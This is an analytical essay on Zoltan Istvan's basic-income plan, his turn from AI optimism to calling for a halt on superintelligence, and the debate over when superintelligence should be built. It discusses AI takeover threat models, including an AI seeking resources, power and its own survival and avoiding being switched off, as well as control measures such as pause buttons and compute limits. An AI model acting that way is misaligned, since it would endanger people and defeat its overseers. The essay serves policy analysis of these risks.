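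Oil may explain some of the gap. FEE, a libertarian foundation, says the government owns more than 3 trillion barrels that are closed to leasing. At $50 a barrel, they would be worth $150 trillion. But extracting the oil costs money, and the government would receive only a share of the price. Three trillion barrels would also cover world consumption for about 80 years, so nobody could sell it quickly at $50. Existing leases are far cheaper than Istvan's plan requires. NRDC's *Why Are the Feds Leasing Public Lands to Big Oil* estimates that a fifth of the leased acreage went for $10 an acre, although drillers also owe royalties on what they produce.

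Istvan fairly objected to comparisons with current income because the Bureau of Land Management has a mandate to conserve land and doesn't try to maximize profit. Better management could presumably raise more money, but it would have to raise far more, because FEE says the fees agencies collect from federal land don't cover those agencies' expenses.

Istvan's claim that taxes need not rise depended on his assuming an implausibly high rent. With realistic rents, the government would have to raise taxes or cut the monthly payment to almost nothing. Cutting the payment would be especially bad for poor people if welfare had already ended. Even a fully funded dividend would address only lost income. Because the money would come from land, it wouldn't give people a share of the profits from AI or any say over the companies that own it. It also wouldn't protect them from a hostile superintelligence.

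### The libertarian objection

Libertarians objected to basic incomes in general, not just to Istvan's. Econlib (2016), a free-market economics site, argued that any version with a chance of passing would hugely increase federal spending and taxes. According to Econlib's *Chris Freiman's Unpersuasive Case for a UBI*, paying $10,000 a year to each of 206.8 million adult citizens would cost about $2.07 trillion, while abolishing every anti-poverty program would save $952 billion. The government would still have to find another $1.1 trillion.

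Istvan replied that rent isn't a tax. In a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, he said he was calling the plan a Federal Land Dividend because the name "sits better with libertarians". He later argued that it returns to the people the value of land the government is now hoarding. That argument has some merit, since a libertarian who thinks the government should never have owned the land might well want citizens to have the proceeds. But in 2016 Econlib had proposed the simpler option of giving people the land itself. Under Istvan's plan, the government would remain the landlord of much of the American West, inspect what the tenants had done, and send everyone money each month. He said the plan would shrink government. The government might need fewer welfare officers, but it would handle far more money.

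Dymek asked Istvan how a libertarian could support basic income, free education, space exploration and public investment in science. Istvan laughed and said that many libertarians "say I'm no libertarian at all". He thought they had achieved so little because they were impractical, given that by his figure 49 percent of Americans already depended on government services. He also wanted the state to pay for housing for San Francisco's homeless people and force them to live in it, adding, "There's where my libertarianism ends".

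He made a similar concession to Mediaite about life extension. He feared that billionaires would use the technology and leave everyone else behind, so he now supported government grants, if necessary, to secure the universal right he had claimed in 2017. In this case, he said, "a little bit of big government is fine". The same reasoning applies to the neurolace. If people are safe from AI only once they have merged with it, anyone who can't afford an implant is in danger, and the state would have to pay for the implants too. Istvan was willing to enlarge the government so that nobody missed out on new technology, but he did not yet want it to control how quickly companies built AI.

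## His turn towards stopping superintelligence, 2021–2026

After his 2020 campaigns, Istvan took a master's degree in practical ethics at the University of Oxford. In early 2026 he told Shapira, whose podcast Doom Debates is about the danger of AI wiping out humanity, that he had essentially specialized in AI ethics there and had studied under Nick Bostrom, among others. He said he had been optimistic about AI for many years but realized after Oxford that it "could just as easily go the other way".

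Istvan moved gradually from optimism to wanting a ban. In the essays he wrote as a student, he doubted that anyone would stop superintelligence and looked for ways to get it to treat people well.

### Staying on good terms with a superintelligence

In his Newsweek essay *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*, Istvan proposed robot rights as a kind of insurance. He thought a superintelligence could be thousands of times more powerful than humans by the end of the century, and that it might protect or even reward a species that had treated early AI kindly. He compared this to Pascal's wager, with an AI in place of God. When he shared the essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, he said it explored some of his work at Oxford.

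Istvan considered three alternatives. He thought countries were unlikely to stop developing AGI, for the same reason they had kept building nuclear weapons. He thought doing nothing was risky because the damage people do to the environment might aggravate an AI. As a candidate, he had presented merging with AI as his main safeguard, but he now wrote that there was "no guarantee" it would work and that it might make the AI "feel violated".

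Critics of Pascal have long objected that nobody knows what God would reward, and the same objection applies to a superintelligence, which might not feel gratitude at all. Robot rights also have a practical drawback, because an owner may not be free to switch off a robot that has a right to exist. Istvan also mentioned Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help bring it about. He later called for a halt, which anyone who took that threat seriously would avoid doing.

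He made a related argument in Merion West's *Could AI Become Angry at Humans for Causing Environmental Destruction?*, suggesting that AGI would quickly decide that humans are bad stewards of the planet. He still called himself a "libertarian-minded technologist" and opposed deindustrialization, but he wanted people to reduce their carbon footprint because they might otherwise have to contend with "a new apex predator". This advice is doubtful, since an AI that cared about nature might want far more than lower emissions, and an AI that wanted the planet's resources for itself would have no reason to spare people for emitting less.

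*Cyborg Rights* (Huffman, 2023) quotes an article by Istvan from October 19, 2023, titled *Creating Sapient Technology and Cyborg Rights Should Happen Soon*. The title suggests that Istvan still wanted people to build thinking machines quickly.

By January 2025 he was more worried about control. In a Newsweek essay excerpted in OnTheIssues' *Zoltan Istvan on Technology*, he warned that even with regulation, programmers would be able to release autonomous AIs "into the wild". Some might do it for kicks, for profit, or as terrorism against the world economy. In another Newsweek essay that year, after an exchange with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he urged a halt.

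### The 2026 campaign

In April 2025 Istvan announced that he was running for governor of California again, this time as a Democrat. He told Merion West readers that he would protect them from AI, and wrote in *Why I'm Running for Governor of California* that he wanted to save the state and the country from its dangers. He told Shapira that he had begun with a "much more focused doomsday message", but people ignored it, so he switched to basic income, the space industry and a more cheerful tone.

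His slogan became "One robot, one household", and he promised to lend, lease or sell a humanoid robot to every home in California. He expected AI to take about 90 percent of jobs within five to seven years. He planned to pay for a basic income partly by taxing the work of robots and AI, and he still hoped to lease out federal land.

Much of the rest of the platform was about removing rules. Istvan wanted to loosen regulations on housing and infrastructure, offer free state land to space companies, and build seven new cities of more than a million people each, far from the residents who usually block construction. These proposals don't conflict with halting superintelligence, because a badly built apartment block endangers only the people in and around it, while superintelligence might kill everyone. Istvan didn't make this argument to Shapira.

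Istvan left superintelligence out of his platform and said he very rarely mentioned it because "it just loses votes". Voters who heard about it, he said, looked at him "like some freak". His campaign had asked 33 people in Santa Monica about their main concerns, and about seven in ten put affordability and avoiding homelessness first. He planned to win on a basic platform, then let "the real Zoltan" come out once he was in office and make existential risk a top priority.

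He may have been right about the votes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks, which found that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But people who hold that view can still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as grocery prices. Istvan's plan was flawed because a halt that lasts for years needs public support, and a governor who had hidden his top priority would have no mandate for it. He never faced this problem because he decided he wasn't competitive enough and ended his campaign before the June 2 primary.

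### Even odds

When Shapira asked for his "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, Istvan put the chance that AI ends up killing most human beings at 50 percent or higher. He expected this to happen in less than a decade if it happened at all. Otherwise, he thought AI might lift people up or merge with them, but it might also leave them behind, as people leave an anthill in the yard.

He chose 50 percent because he thought it was impossible to know which way things would go. This is a poor reason, because someone who has no idea whether a stranger owns a boat shouldn't conclude that the chance is 50 percent, and Istvan had listed more than two outcomes. The number is best read as a sign that he took the danger very seriously and couldn't rule out either result.

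His sense of when superintelligence would arrive came partly from a gathering of about 80 AI experts at a San Francisco mansion. Nobody he talked to there thought it was more than three to five years away, and at least four were building bunkers or buying islands. He was depressed for two weeks afterward. The guests knew the technology well, but they weren't a representative sample of researchers, because the event focused on the idea that AI could be a "worthy successor" to humanity.

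Istvan expected a disaster mainly because of predation, which he said he had studied a lot at Oxford. He thought an AI would probably want resources, power and its own survival. It would then see humans as a threat, as any creature sees a rival, and whoever was most powerful would win. Earlier, during his 2016 campaign, he had hoped for a machine free of the selfishness of "mammals".

The comparison with predators is weak, because animals evolved to compete for food and AI did not. A better argument for the same conclusion is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and others developed. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI might seek both even if nobody gave it an instinct to do so. Istvan's point about threats is also less convincing for a more powerful AI, since people rarely feel threatened by ants. But people still pave over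 anthills when they want the land, so the danger from competition for resources remains.

He also compared creating superintelligence to inviting aliens to Earth. Nobody would invite aliens more powerful than humans, he said, however cool it seemed. The argument works even if the aliens might be friendly, because people couldn't do anything about it if they were hostile. The obvious reply is that engineers design an AI and so have some influence over its goals, while nobody has any influence over aliens. How much that helps depends on whether engineers can shape a mind far smarter than their own. In 2015, Istvan had simply assumed that people could control one.

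Near the end of the interview, Istvan said that his ideas "haven't really changed much" and that the future had come a lot closer. His goals had stayed the same. He still wanted to end death and merge with machines, and he had told Prince in 2017 that someone would eventually have to step in. But his claim doesn't fit his story of losing his optimism at Oxford. A shorter timeline can't explain the change either, because someone who hopes to live forever should be delighted that superintelligence was arriving early if people could control it.

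### Welcoming AI and stopping superintelligence

Istvan reconciled his old enthusiasm with his new fear by distinguishing AI from superintelligence. He told Shapira that he welcomed the AI age but "not necessarily the superintelligence age". He wanted to advance AI to the point where people could merge with it or use it everywhere in daily life, but to delay superintelligence until people could fully merge with it or control it.

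Istvan's "automated abundance economy" needs AI that is already close to the superintelligence he wanted to stop. He thought that in ten years perhaps 1 or 2 percent of people would still work, because AI would be better than them at everything, and that AI would start winning Nobel Prizes within a year or two. The AI he promised voters differs from the AI he wanted to stop only in how far it exceeds humans, and he offered no test for that, so it is hard to draw a line between them. If AI can also upgrade itself within weeks, as he believed in 2015, a halt would have to begin well before superintelligence and would mean giving up some of the abundance.

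A government could set a rule that is easier to check, such as a limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model. This limit would stop some harmless systems and might miss some dangerous ones, but inspectors could check it by counting chips.

Istvan had no settled view about who should decide. He suggested "a UN of AI" or a new international body, and he wanted to start with a deal with China. Shapira asked whether he would support a treaty organization and hardware with a pause button that a central authority could press. Istvan supported this "one hundred percent" but said it was unrealistic because so many world leaders are egotistical. He would prefer treaties, but he thought the most likely outcome was a world government with top-down authority, and that it would almost certainly not come about peacefully.

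A world government that can stop research everywhere is nearly the opposite of the "undisturbed and unregulated" science that Istvan demanded in 2017. Libertarians would also ask what would keep it from abusing its power once it has the chips and the inspectors. Istvan had worried in 2015 about any single group having that much power over others, but he didn't raise this with Shapira.

Istvan's warning that rogue programmers will release autonomous AIs whatever the law says is an obvious objection to a ban on superintelligence, but it also gives governments a reason to act before anyone builds one. Releasing a copy of an existing AI is much easier than building the first superintelligence. A teenager can release a copy from a home computer, while building a superintelligence has so far seemed to require data centers that are expensive and hard to hide. The warning is therefore a good argument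 against relying on rules for how people use a superintelligence that already exists.

The objection becomes stronger if better algorithms let small groups build powerful AI on cheap hardware. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known supporters of a global ban, therefore want nations to prohibit both large computing facilities and research into better algorithms. Banning that research would mean policing what people may study and publish. Istvan didn't say whether he would support such a ban.

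China is the harder problem. Istvan told Shapira that the United States needs to win the AI race, and that if it stopped, China would create AI first. He thought the world was almost certainly "on the Titanic". He could say that he wanted to win the race for ordinary AI and stop the development of superintelligence, but the same companies would be developing both with much the same chips and engineers, and every advance in ordinary AI would bring superintelligence closer.

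*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which developers race despite fearing a catastrophe. Each might prefer that everybody stop, but stopping alone just lets the others get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could push countries toward a moratorium. Istvan's estimate supports this argument, because winning the race is worth much less if it carries a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, including the winner. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to sign a treaty and verify compliance, but Chinese and American leaders would both have to believe it.

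### How long would someone who wants to live forever wait?

If superintelligence could cure aging, a halt would mean that some people die while they wait for a safe one, which Istvan in particular should care about. In his paper on this tradeoff, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it, unless the risk of killing everyone is above about 97 percent. At Istvan's figure of 50 percent, a person could expect 700 more years instead of 40.

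Istvan called a 50 percent risk "too high for me", but he only wanted to delay superintelligence, so it is more relevant to compare building it now with building it later. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The numbers in the following example are simplified and are not a forecast. Suppose a person's only goal is to survive until a superintelligence ends aging, and they consider dying of old age as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

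1. If developers build superintelligence in 2026 with a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, the person has a 50 percent chance of making it.
2. If they wait until 2040, the person must first survive 14 years. With 40 years left on average, the risk of death is about 2.5 percent a year, so the chance of surviving the delay is 0.975 to the power of 14, or about 70 percent.
3. The person then faces whatever AI risk is left. If safety research has cut it to 10 percent, the total chance is 70 percent times 90 percent, or 63 percent, and waiting was better. If the risk has only fallen to 40 percent, the total is 42 percent, and waiting was worse.

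The two options are equal when the AI risk in 2040 is about 29 percent. That threshold depends heavily on a person's age and health.

| Yearly risk of death | Chance of living until 2040 | Waiting is better if the AI risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 46% |
| 2.5% | 70% | 29% |
| 5% (roughly an American aged 80) | 49% | No level is low enough |

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on its length. If 2.5 percent of people die each year, fewer than half survive 28 years, so a delay that long would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

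If aging could be cured without superintelligence, delaying superintelligence would do much less harm. Bostrom gives the example of age-related decline slowing by 90 percent within five years, which might make it sensible to wait 50 years. Istvan has written in Merion West that people will probably stay mortal "for centuries more" without a dramatic increase in money and scientists for life extension. If he is right, nearly everyone alive would die of old age under a halt without that increase. His 2026 platform included a city dedicated to longevity research, though he seems not to have noticed how well this fits with a halt.

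Caring about other people also changes the answer. Istvan told guests at the mansion that he wanted his wife, two daughters and society to live indefinitely too. His daughters are young, so they are closer to the first row of the table, where even a small improvement in safety justifies the wait.

Bostrom's more complicated models account for how quickly safety improves, how much people discount the future, and how much better life would become. In the version with steady safety progress, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon drops, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. He thinks researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to test, so he often favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. This is fairly close to Istvan's wish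 to welcome AI but stop short of superintelligence, though Bostrom would begin the pause earlier. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom found Bostrom's paper reckless. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, but Haggstrom cares about those generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. His objection about future generations matters most for the numbers, because counting them can justify a delay that most people alive today wouldn't survive.

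### Transhumanists who oppose a halt

Goertzel, whose exchange with Istvan preceded the call for a halt, wants to build AGI faster. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate recorded by Shapira, Goertzel argued for decentralized acceleration and was optimistic that superintelligence would benefit humanity. Spreading AGI among many developers would help with a problem that worried Istvan in 2015, a single government owning the only superintelligence. It doesn't help with predation, because if each system might turn on people, having more of them makes it more likely that one will, unless the friendly ones can restrain the others.

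Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) relies on that hope. The essay attacks a Future of Life Institute statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports building it. It argues that the companies, armies and investors behind AI will ignore a ban, as they ignored the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. It also argues that if Western countries did comply, research would move to China, North Korea or criminal groups, and it concludes that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one.

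The failed pause is weak evidence because it was a voluntary request, not a treaty with inspectors. The last step works only if somebody knows how to build a good superintelligence, and supporters of a halt deny that anybody does. The point about China is stronger, because a halt that binds only the most careful developers could put less careful ones ahead. Istvan largely accepts this point.

Enforcement aside, the essay's author opposes any ban because they believe that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty. Many guests at the San Francisco mansion similarly told Istvan that they had a moral or evolutionary duty to create superintelligence. He answered that his own code was to live indefinitely. Better safety research could not settle this disagreement, because someone who sees AI as humanity's rightful heir may accept the end of humanity, while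 Istvan became a transhumanist to avoid dying.
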